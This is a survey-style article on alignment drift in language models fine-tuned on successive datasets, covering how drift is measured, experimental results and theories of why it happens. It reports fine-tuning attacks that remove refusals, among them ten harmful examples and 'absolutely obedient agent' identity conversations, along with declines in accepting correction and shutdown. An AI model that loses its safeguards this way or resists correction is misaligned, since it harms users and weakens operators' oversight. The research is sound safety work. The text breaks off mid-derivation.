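# Alignment drift in models fine-tuned on streams of new data, and when it can be corrected

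## What is alignment drift, and when is a data stream non-repeating?

Alignment drift happens when later training moves a language model away from its intended behaviour. Suppose a company trains a chat model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, answer truthfully and accept correction from its operators, then trains it further on medical questions. Afterwards the model refuses fewer of the dangerous requests, even though the medical data contained none. Developers update models repeatedly because training a large model from scratch costs too much, so drift can build up. How far they can correct it depends largely on whether anything in the sequence of updates stays fixed or comes back.

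### How training changes a model

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides training into stages. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, websites and papers. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning on instructions and good answers makes it better at following them, and alignment training then uses people's judgements to bring its answers closer to what people want. An aligned model is one that has been through these later stages and mostly behaves as its developers intended.

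Further fine-tuning starts from the weights that alignment training produced. At each step, the training program takes a few examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on them (the gradient), and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This calculation doesn't take refusals or truthfulness into account unless the examples involve them. The same weights produce the answers to medical questions and to dangerous requests, so a step that improves one set of answers can change the other.

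Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) measures the model's error against example answers. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the example answer. A token the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so SFT pushes the model hardest where the example differs most from what it would have written.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no example answers. The model writes its own, a program checks each one (is the sum correct, does the code pass its tests?), and training makes the successful answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. It compares the model with a reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version, and its loss is

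−log σ( β [ log(p⁺/p⁺ref) − log(p⁻/p⁻ref) ] ),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly departures from the reference model count. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than the reference model did.

LoRA limits which numbers training can change, and developers can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training adjusts only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model can still drift, because its behaviour depends on the sum. Deleting BA restores the old model but also removes everything it learned from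 the new data.

### The formal problem

θ0 denotes the weights of the aligned model, and D1, D2, …, DT denote the datasets in order of arrival. Round t starts from the latest weights, trains on Dt and ends with θt. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models with LoRA on four datasets (T = 4), starting with general instructions, then school mathematics, then medical exam questions, then reading comprehension, with one pass through each dataset.

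Let m be a measure of intended behaviour on which higher is better. The drift after round t is

Δ(t) = m(θ0) − m(θt),

and the problem is to make the error on each new task as small as possible while Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t from 1 to T, where δ is the drift that the developer will tolerate. Bach and colleagues state the problem this way, with the VISAGE score described below as m. Where a behaviour should not move in either direction, the absolute size of the change replaces the difference.

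Each model is always compared with θ0. If the developer compared each model only with the one before it, a model that lost 2 points per round would pass a 3-point tolerance every time but score 20 points lower after ten rounds. The developer also needs enough test data to tell whether a change is within the tolerance. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, used a margin of 5 percentage points and could not determine statistically whether the change was within it for 10 of their 60 measurements after SFT.

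Research on continual learning, which means training on a sequence of tasks, usually aims instead for low error on all of D1 to DT together. The main problem it addresses is forgetting, the rise in error on earlier tasks after training on later ones. Here the behaviour to preserve was present before training on D1, and the datasets may contain no examples of it. A model can therefore keep everything it learned from the stream and still drift. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B without any safeguard, its scores on earlier tasks rose by 0.2 points on average, but it complied with an average of 44% of harmful test requests over the four rounds.

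### Measuring drift

That last figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Testers send the model a fixed list of requests, often the 520 in the AdvBench collection, and a judge decides whether each response complies. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple search for refusal phrases. Drift is the ASR of θt minus the ASR of θ0.

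The choice of judge matters most when attack success rates are low. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic judges to identical responses. Of 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one judge counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%, while a human annotator counted 5.0%. A developer who switched between those two judges from one round to the next would record almost six percentage points of drift even if the model had not changed.

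Keeping the same judge helps, but training can also change the form of the answers in ways that mislead the judge. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from judging answers by searching for set phrases. A version of LLaMA2 without alignment training kept repeating its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and the search counted the repetition as a refusal.

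*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and both measure it validly. Testers who count a request as successful when any of 50 attempts works are estimating a different quantity from testers who try once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds 64% of the time. The paper also objects that most such studies treat safety and refusal as the same thing. A model that refuses as reliably as before may have become less truthful, which its ASR would not show.

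Benchmark scores cover more aspects of alignment. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Elcock and colleagues used a collection of benchmarks to track 15 aspects, including truthfulness, social bias and willingness to accept shutdown. Averaging the scores can conceal drift. After SFT, 28 of their 60 measurements had gone up and 30 had gone down, so the gains and losses largely cancelled.

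A single score can also mislead. In some runs, the models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with a user against the evidence, shifted early in training and then partly recovered, even though their internal representations moved further from the starting point at every checkpoint. Most benchmarks also mark answers only as right or wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that a model's confidence can change while its score stays the same.

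KL divergence detects such changes because it compares probabilities directly. It is the average of log(pt/p0) over answers drawn from θt, where pt and p0 are the probabilities that θt and θ0 give to the same answer. It is zero only if the two models behave identically on the prompts tested. If θ0 refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and θt refuses it half the time, the divergence on that request is about 1.6, which is large, counting only whether the model refuses or complies. But if only one prompt in a thousand is of that kind and nothing else has changed, the average over all prompts is 0.0016, which hardly reflects the failure.

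KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. A model moves away from θ0 whether it becomes more truthful or less, and Elcock and colleagues found that training with a penalty on KL divergence undid good changes along with bad ones. Distances are hard to compare between models too. In one test by Bach and colleagues, a LLaMA model at a divergence of 0.14 from its aligned version had an ASR of 15.1%, while a Qwen model at 0.17 had an ASR of 5.8%.

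The VISAGE score, which Peng and colleagues introduced, concerns the weights around a model as well as the model itself. They add random noise to the weights in growing amounts and measure the ASR at each step. For small amounts the ASR hardly moves, and then it jumps. They named the flat region the safety basin. With d as a random direction, scaled layer by layer to the size of the model's own weights,

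VISAGE = average of [ 100 − ASR(θ + αd) ],

where α ranges evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 and the average leaves out points at which every harmful request succeeds. Loosely, the score expresses how far one can disturb the weights before safety fails. Strictly it is closer to the average depth of the basin, as Peng and colleagues note, and they leave a separate measure of its width to later work.

VISAGE can distinguish between models whose attack success rates are too similar to rank. LLaMA2-7B-chat complied with one of the 520 AdvBench requests and LLaMA3-8B-instruct with two, too few to rank them, but their VISAGE scores were 85.3 and 90.4. The score depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. Removing the prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

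A more serious limit is that the noise is random, while fine-tuning moves the weights along a path almost at right angles to a typical random direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that most random directions do no harm up to a certain distance, that a short step in the worst direction destroys all of a model's abilities, and that ordinary fine-tuning falls somewhere between. A high VISAGE score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe when fine-tuned on the next dataset. The score also takes a lot of computation. With three directions, 20 steps and 80 requests, which is roughly the original setup, one score requires 4,800 responses. Because the score has no usable gradient, a training program cannot optimise it directly.

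### Four kinds of stream

The order in which datasets arrive, and whether any return, determines what a developer can learn from earlier rounds. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that trains a self-driving car to detect pedestrians. The company drives the car in one country until the detector works well there, then ships it to the next.

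If the car repeatedly tours the same five countries on a fixed route, the tasks return in a cycle, and the company knows when each will come back. An online shop that retrains its model on every season's orders faces a similar cycle.

The company might instead draw the next country from a hat and put the slip back each time. Countries still return, but irregularly. After ten draws, there is an 11% chance that a given one of the five has not come up. If the company keeps each slip out of the hat, every country comes up exactly once, in random order. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate cases, random orderings with and without replacement. Without replacement, no country repeats, but the countries already visited are a random sample of the five, so experience there is some guide to the rest.

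In the remaining case, the source of the data changes. For example, electric scooters become common on the streets, a government rewrites the rules for crossings, or the manufacturer fits a different camera. A fixed set of data collected at the start would not include these conditions, and later rounds need not resemble earlier ones.

In a non-repeating stream, no dataset or task appears twice. Drawing each country once produces such a stream, and so does a changing source, as long as old conditions do not return. Image recognition researchers often test a strict version, in which each class of object appears in only one stage of training. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) gives the formal condition and argues for also testing streams with repetition. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024), Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues treat repetition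 as a matter of degree, given by the probability that a class already seen will appear again.

They also distinguish repetition from replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into later training. In replay, the developer must have kept the old examples and chooses which to reuse, whereas the environment determines what recurs in a repeating stream. A non-repeating stream therefore still counts as non-repeating when the developer uses replay, even though the model sees some old examples again.

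### Repeated trials and stable targets

A correction may rely on a repeated trial, which is another attempt at the same task under the same conditions. It may also rely on a stable target, which is a standard of correct behaviour that stays the same from round to round. Many methods need both.

When both hold, engineers can use iterative learning control. Bristow, in *Iterative Learning Control*, defines this as a technique in which a controller uses the error from the last run of a task to adjust its commands before the next run. Moore (2022) describes the classic example, a welding robot on a car assembly line. The robot waits in its home position until a door panel arrives, makes a series of welds at set points, and returns to that position. If a weld lands two millimetres too far left, the robot can aim further right on the next panel.

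The two assumptions are separate in the technique's mathematics. In *System Equivalence Transformation*, Meng and Zhang (2019) write the machine's dynamics, its starting state, the outside disturbances and the path it should follow as separate terms, each with a fixed part and a part that may vary from run to run. The path is the target and the other terms are the conditions of the trial, so either the target or the conditions can vary while the other stays fixed.

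The same is true of fine-tuning. A bank might fine-tune a model every month from θ0 on the same dataset, while its lawyers keep changing which investment questions the model must refuse. The trial repeats exactly, but the target changes, so last month's error was measured against rules that no longer apply.

The reverse was true in the four-round experiment by Bach and colleagues. The target was stable, because they sent the model the same AdvBench requests and used the same judge after every round, but each dataset came only once. The test after the mathematics round can show that the model now refuses less often, but there is no second mathematics round to correct this in. Whether what was learned from that test helps in the medical round depends on how similar the two rounds are.

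Even a stream that returns in a cycle may not strictly repeat, because repeated trials must all start from the same state. The robot starts every run from its home position, but if the mathematics data came back in a fifth or sixth round, training would start from weights that all the rounds in between had changed. The developer could make the trial a true repeat by restoring the weights saved before the first mathematics round, but would then lose what the model had learned since.

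## How much does behaviour drift when models are fine-tuned on new data?

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They tested each model on 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Fine-tuning raised the share of responses rated 5 from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than 20 cents, and the Llama run took five weight updates.

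Fine-tuning can make models more harmful even when the examples contain nothing harmful. In another test, ten harmless conversations taught the models to call themselves an "absolutely obedient agent", and the rate of harmful responses reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. Those conversations were written as an attacker might write them, but ordinary data also raised the rates. After one pass through Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a similar collection, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively.

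In Qi and colleagues' experiments, larger training updates, and updates calculated from fewer examples at a time, generally did more damage. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the easiest to weaken.

### Drift across many kinds of behaviour

Those tests covered only compliance with harmful requests. Elcock and colleagues tracked their 15 aspects of alignment in four Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on maths problems and programming problems, using SFT in some runs and RLVR in others.

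Scores moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR, counting rises and falls alike. By the 5-point criterion, 18 of the 60 measurements shifted after SFT and 3 after RLVR. The changes after SFT ranged from −26 to +18.4 points, and the largest were in safety and in controllability, a group of tests that includes accepting correction and seeking power. About half the changes were improvements, so the 4.96-point average measures the size of the changes, whether good or bad. Each measurement also averages the maths run and the programming run, in which opposite changes partly cancel, so a single model may have drifted further than the average shows.

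All three shifts after RLVR occurred in the largest model, Llama3.1-8B. It became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes. But it also made up more facts, because it answered more questions that it should have declined for lack of knowledge.

RLVR's advantage is hard to attribute to the method alone. The RLVR runs made fewer than half as many updates as the SFT runs, and their learning rate (the setting that scales each update) was a quarter to half as large. They also included a small KL penalty, and a stronger KL penalty reduced drift when Elcock and colleagues added it to SFT. Each combination of model, method and dataset had only one run, so how much results vary between repeat runs is unknown.

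Elcock and colleagues also measured the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. For each of seven behaviours, they collected contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, averaged the activations for each group, and measured the distance between the two averages. SFT shrank this distance for several behaviours, including refusal, while RLVR mostly preserved it. Changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value.

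The representations kept changing while sycophancy partly recovered, so a score that returns to its old level is weak evidence that the model has returned to its old state. The next round of fine-tuning in a sequence would start from the altered state. Stopping early wouldn't have avoided the problem either, since one Qwen model trained on maths had already lost 7.4 points on following instructions at the first checkpoint, and 11.8 by the end.

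### More passes through the same data

Drift depends on the amount of training as well as its content. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models for up to 20 epochs (passes through the dataset) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent before training and after 5, 10 and 20 epochs of plain SFT.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
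|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 → 95.5 → 97.6 → 100 | 23.6 → 98.5 → 100 → 100 | 12.1 → 98.8 → 100 → 100 |
| School maths | 1.5 → 7.6 → 9.4 → 14.5 | 23.6 → 29.4 → 34.5 → 42.0 | 12.1 → 14.5 → 19.3 → 31.6 |
| Database code | 1.5 → 28.5 → 36.4 → 45.0 | 23.6 → 34.5 → 41.3 → 62.4 | 12.1 → 27.0 → 39.4 → 52.8 |

Zhang and colleagues call the rise after training on maths and code milder, as it is when compared with 100%. But a model that complies with about half of all harmful requests after learning to write database queries has still lost most of its protection. Small differences in the table may mean little, because the table gives 27.0% for Qwen after five epochs of code and the paper gives 21.8% elsewhere.

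The datasets also differ in size. At 64 examples per update, five epochs take about ten updates on the harmful data, nearly 600 on all the maths data and about 6,000 on all the code data. So about ten updates on harmful examples did far more damage than thousands on code. The gap between code and maths is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on code caused more drift per epoch but also involved about ten times as many updates.

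The steady rise conflicts with an earlier result. When Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca for more epochs, the share of responses with the worst rating did not necessarily go up. They suspected overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that its other answers get worse, including its answers to harmful requests. Both results could be right, since the studies used different datasets, models and judges.

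Neither experiment tests a non-repeating stream. Over twenty epochs, a model sees the same examples twenty times, whereas each of twenty rounds of updates would use new examples.

### Several datasets in a row

Bach and colleagues ran three models through their four-round fine-tuning sequence, three times each. The datasets were Dolly for general instructions, GSM8K for maths, MedMCQA for medicine and SQuAD v2 for reading comprehension.

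With plain fine-tuning, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 36.7% over the four stages for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.2% to an average of 44.2% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B averaged 16.6%, but Bach and colleagues give no starting rate for it, so its drift is unknown.

The results varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 13.6, 22.5 and 7.7 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between stages. But they do not report the rate after each stage. LLaMA's 44.2% could come from a steady climb or from an early jump followed by a partial recovery, and a developer would want to respond differently to each.

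It is also unclear how much of the drift comes from training in several rounds. In a separate test, Bach and colleagues trained on 3,000 random examples from Dolly alone, and the rates reached only 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.8% for LLaMA. But that test used a fifth of the sequence's learning rate, so the number of rounds wasn't the only difference between the two setups.

How much a model forgot did not reliably predict these rates. LLaMA had the highest rate despite forgetting almost nothing. Qwen3-4B had the lowest, although its maths accuracy fell from 76.6% after the maths round to 40.4% at the end.

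In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) report the missing measurements after each round, though for three rounds instead of four. They trained two models on 5,000 examples each of Python code, summaries of German news and science questions, in all six possible orders. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent at the start and after each round of plain fine-tuning.

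| Order of training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 52.1 → 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 5.8 → 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| Summaries, code, science | 52.1 → 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 5.8 → 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 52.1 → 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 5.8 → 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| Science, code, summaries | 52.1 → 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |
| Summaries, science, code | 52.1 → 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 5.8 → 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
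| Science, summaries, code | 52.1 → 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |

Every sequence ended above its starting level. On average, the rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order made a large difference. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% after training on the same 15,000 examples. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because three runs of the first order with different random seeds had standard deviations of only 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama.

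The effect of a dataset depended on what came before it. Code raised Llama's rate by 24.6 points when it came first, but lowered the rate of both models whenever it came last. Science questions raised Llama's rate by under 5 points in the first round and by 13 or 22 points in the last. A developer therefore can't predict the drift from a sequence by measuring each dataset separately and adding up the results.

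A stream can cause drift even when the task stays the same. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three non-overlapping batches and trained models on them in turn. The attack success rate rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, drifted less in the mixed sequences, where its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

Part of this drift was a general loss of caution, which also reduced needless refusals. Before training, Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious. After the three rounds, it refused 12.3% of them on average. A developer who tested only harmless requests would see an improvement and miss the damage.

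All these rates depend on the choice of test requests. In the sequence by Bach and colleagues, LLaMA averaged 44.2% on AdvBench but 27.8% on another collection, HarmBench. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that judges which search for set phrases can also exaggerate drift, because they undercount refusals in fine-tuned models. The attack success rates in the two tables come from a trained classifier, which avoids that error.

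### Longer sequences

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA in five successive rounds, one each on medicine, law, code, finance and general science. Each round used about 5,000 examples and three epochs. Their safety score is the average of three percentages, which measure refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Under plain fine-tuning, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 over the five rounds.

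The losses per round were 13.1, 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8 points, so they grew for three rounds and then shrank. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to refusals approaching a floor. If that is right, the smaller losses in the later rounds don't show that the model had become more stable.

Refusals can't account for the whole decline. If a model went from refusing everything to refusing nothing, the average of the three scores would fall by only 33.3 points, but it fell by 66.5. The scores for truthfulness and freedom from bias must also have fallen, by an average of at least about 50 points each. The largest change in any of the 60 measurements that Elcock and colleagues made after SFT was 26 points. Their models went through one adaptation instead of five, but the difference between the results is large enough that the *SafeAnchor* figures should be replicated before anyone uses them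 to predict how fast other models would drift.

The two studies that varied the order also got different results. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of medicine, law and code, and the score after three rounds, an average of three measures, was always between 40.5 and 44.9. Averaging can dampen an effect on refusals, but probably not enough to explain the difference between the studies. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a 32.5-point spread for Llama, and a third of that is still almost 11 points, compared with 4.4 for Guo and colleagues. The models, tasks and amounts of training all differed, and any of them might be responsible.

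Five rounds is also fewer than a company might run, since a model updated every week would pass that number in little more than a month. None of these experiments followed a deployed model, whose developer may change the data, training settings and system prompt between updates. Extending the five-round curve to fifty rounds would be guesswork, particularly since training on one more dataset lowered the attack success rate in some of the three-round sequences and raised it in others.

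## Why does harmless new data change behaviour it never mentions?

Drift is possible because the same weights produce all of a model's answers, but that doesn't explain why it so often weakens refusals or why it can happen so fast. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The elasticity explanation is that models slide back towards what they learned in pre-training because there was far less alignment data than pre-training data. The theory of rebound and driving forces attributes drift to refusals that are too uniform, combined with the pull of the new data. The curvature explanation is that a training path can start out safe and then bend into directions that refusals depend on. The force theory fits more of the experimental results than the other two, although nobody has measured the forces in a language model.

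Under any of these explanations, training on one prompt has to affect the answer to another. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this influence step by step. To a first approximation, one SFT step on a training example u changes the model's raw token scores on another prompt o by

Δz(o) = η K(o,u) [ p(u) − π(u) ],

where η is the learning rate, p(u) holds the target probabilities for the next token and π(u) holds the model's current ones. K, the kernel, measures how far the weight changes that alter one answer also alter the other. If K is close to zero, the example has no effect on the prompt. But a medical answer and a harmful answer might both begin with "Here are the steps", and then training on one could make the other more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that some made-up facts arise in this way, when a model answers one question with phrases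 it learned as the answer to another.

### Elasticity

A language model can compress text. A token to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token at one half takes 1 bit and a token at 1/1,024 takes 10. The average code length on a dataset therefore measures the same thing as the training loss. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use this to analyse a model trained on a huge pre-training set P, a much smaller alignment set A and a still smaller set of new data N. Their theorem compares how the model's compression of P and of A changes as N grows:

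dγ_A/dl = Θ( k · dγ_P/dl ), with k = |P|/|A| and l = |N|/|A|.

Here γ_A and γ_P are compression rates, adjusted to make datasets comparable, and Θ means that the two sides are within a constant factor of each other. If the pre-training set is 100,000 times as large as the alignment set, new data disturb the fit to the alignment set roughly 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training set. The change on each dataset multiplied by its size is about constant. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the softer spring, which stands for the smaller dataset, stretches further.

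The theorem requires k to be very large and l very small. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. A more serious limit for a stream of updates is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for which one came last.

The direction of the change is also less well established than its relative size. Ji and colleagues define the adjusted rate as a constant minus the code length, so a rising rate should mean better compression, yet they interpret the rise as damage. If the three datasets are independent, a little new data would even shorten the average code for the alignment set, because it would put some probability on answers that pre-training had made very rare, and those answers take the most bits to encode. The evidence for elasticity is therefore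 mainly experimental.

In one of these, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones, and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Training later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235, and others negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions used different target answers, and the loss may have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

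In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested how quickly models revert by training Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than those with less. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which is consistent with the models approaching their pre-trained behaviour. Models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones showed the same pattern.

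Reversion was stronger in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training (between 2 and 3 trillion tokens). On the film reviews, DPO produced the same pattern as SFT, and the pattern also held when the order was reversed and the models learned negative text first. Training that makes a model worse is therefore also easy to reverse, so elasticity does not specifically favour bad behaviour.

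In all these reversal tests, however, the later data were the direct opposite of the earlier data. Teaching a model to give unsafe answers will obviously make it less safe. The experiments show that the speed of reversal depends on earlier training, but they don't show that medical or maths data would cause a reversal.

### Rebound and driving forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) calculate how one step of SFT changes an alignment score S, the probability that the model's answer to a randomly chosen prompt is acceptable. In practice a judge decides what is acceptable, so for harmful requests S is 1 minus the attack success rate.

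The calculation is easiest to follow when every answer is a single token and each token counts as either aligned or non-aligned. Let A_i be the probability of token i among the model's aligned answers, and B_i its probability among the non-aligned ones. The model's overall probability for the token is then π_i = S·A_i + (1 − S)·B_i. Suppose also that K is the identity matrix, so that training on a token changes only that token's raw score. The change in S is

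ΔS = η S(1 − S) Σ (A_i − B_i)(p_i − π_i).

Substituting for π_i gives the identity-kernel form of the theorem:

ΔS = η S(1 − S) [ Σ (A_i − B_i) p_i − S Σ A_i² + (1 − S) Σ B_i² ].

The sum that contains p is the driving force. It is positive if the new data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones, and negative if they resemble them less. The rest of the bracket is the rebound force, which depends only on the model. A sum of squares such as Σ A_i² measures narrowness. It equals 1 if all the probability is on one token, and 1/n if it is spread evenly over n tokens.

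Suppose a model has a score of 0.9 and its non-aligned answers are split evenly between two tokens. The squares of these two shares sum to 0.5, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the rebound force. If the model always refuses with the same token, the aligned answers contribute −0.9 × 1, and the rebound force is −0.85. With two equally likely refusal tokens it is −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.40, and with ten it is −0.09 + 0.05 = −0.04. The model refuses equally often in all three cases, but the rebound force is about 21 times as strong with one refusal token as with ten.

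For longer answers, the theorem sums similar terms over every position in the answer. It weights each partial answer by how likely the model is to write it and how uncertain it still is whether the full answer will be aligned. The kernel replaces the simple products with ones that count similar tokens and prompts as partly the same.

The formula for the rebound force doesn't refer to pre-training, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull back to the pre-trained model. If the driving force is zero, the score in the example settles where the two parts of the rebound force cancel, which is at 1/3 with one refusal token and 5/6 with ten, wherever the model started. The rebound force is also only the half of an ordinary gradient that contains −π. If the new examples followed the model's own distribution exactly, the driving force would cancel the rebound force and the score would not change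 on average.

A stronger rebound force can still produce a slower fall in S, because the factor S(1 − S) shrinks as S approaches 1. With one refusal token and no driving force, S falls only about an eighth as fast at 0.99 as at 0.9. In this simple form, the decline should start slowly in a model that refuses very reliably and speed up as refusals weaken.

#### Reversal in both directions

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base models, which had no alignment training, after briefly warming them up on Alpaca. For the main safety test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers to 8,192 prompts from the BeaverTails collection, then on unsafe answers. The models quickly returned to their original level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted.

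They then reversed the experiment, training models first on deliberately bad advice, which can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects (called emergent misalignment), and then on good advice. Misaligned answers dropped sharply within a few steps. The theory allows for reversal in both directions because its formula treats the two classes of answer symmetrically. But the second dataset was again the opposite of the first, so the driving force could account for much of the effect.

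#### Narrow and varied refusals

In a more specific test, Huang and colleagues paired the same harmful requests with four sets of safe answers: a single stock sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary refusals written by Qwen3-8B, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. They trained models on each set, then fine-tuned them on either unsafe answers or the harmless Alpaca data.

Huang and colleagues found that models trained on more varied refusals started out safer. When the researchers compared models at the same level of safety, those trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster, even when the later data were harmless. Of the experiments behind the three accounts, this one comes closest to explaining ordinary drift. It also suggests that varying the wording of refusals during alignment training is an easy precaution.

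The Alpaca experiment does not isolate the rebound force, however. Huang and colleagues reasoned that Alpaca would exert little driving force because it has little to do with safety. But its helpful answers to instructions may well resemble the opening of a harmful answer more than they resemble a refusal. The same kernel also multiplies both forces, so data too unrelated to exert a driving force would produce little rebound either. The models had also trained on Alpaca during the warm-up, so the harmless data returned them to something they had already learned.

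The theorem assumes small SFT steps and a kernel whose relative structure stays roughly stable during training. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether this holds at industrial scale, and they leave DPO and other preference-based methods to later work. They call their results consistency evidence because calculating the forces in a full-sized model is not feasible.

### Curvature

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the puzzle that harmless fine-tuning often damages refusals, even though earlier studies suggest that safe behaviour depends on a small set of directions in the space of weights. A random update should barely move the weights in those directions. If 100 directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights, on average one part in 80 million of the update's squared length lies in them.

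They measure the damage as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers to a set of alignment prompts. For a small change Δθ in the weights, this fall is approximately ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how strongly each small change in the weights alters the probabilities of those answers. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small step does the most damage, and they span the sensitive subspace.

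Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model, H the matrix of its second derivatives and P the projection onto the sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues define the alignment instability condition, which has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions have large eigenvalues in F, and the eigenvalues of all the others add up to very little.
- Initial orthogonality: the gradient points almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, so the length of Pg is at most a small number ε.
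- Curvature coupling: the path bends into the subspace, so the length of F^½PHg is at least some positive number γ.

#### Why the loss grows with the fourth power of time

Training in very small steps moves the weights with velocity −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes too, at a rate of −Hg, so the path has acceleration Hg. After time t,

θ(t) − θ0 = −t g + ½ t² Hg + terms of order t³.

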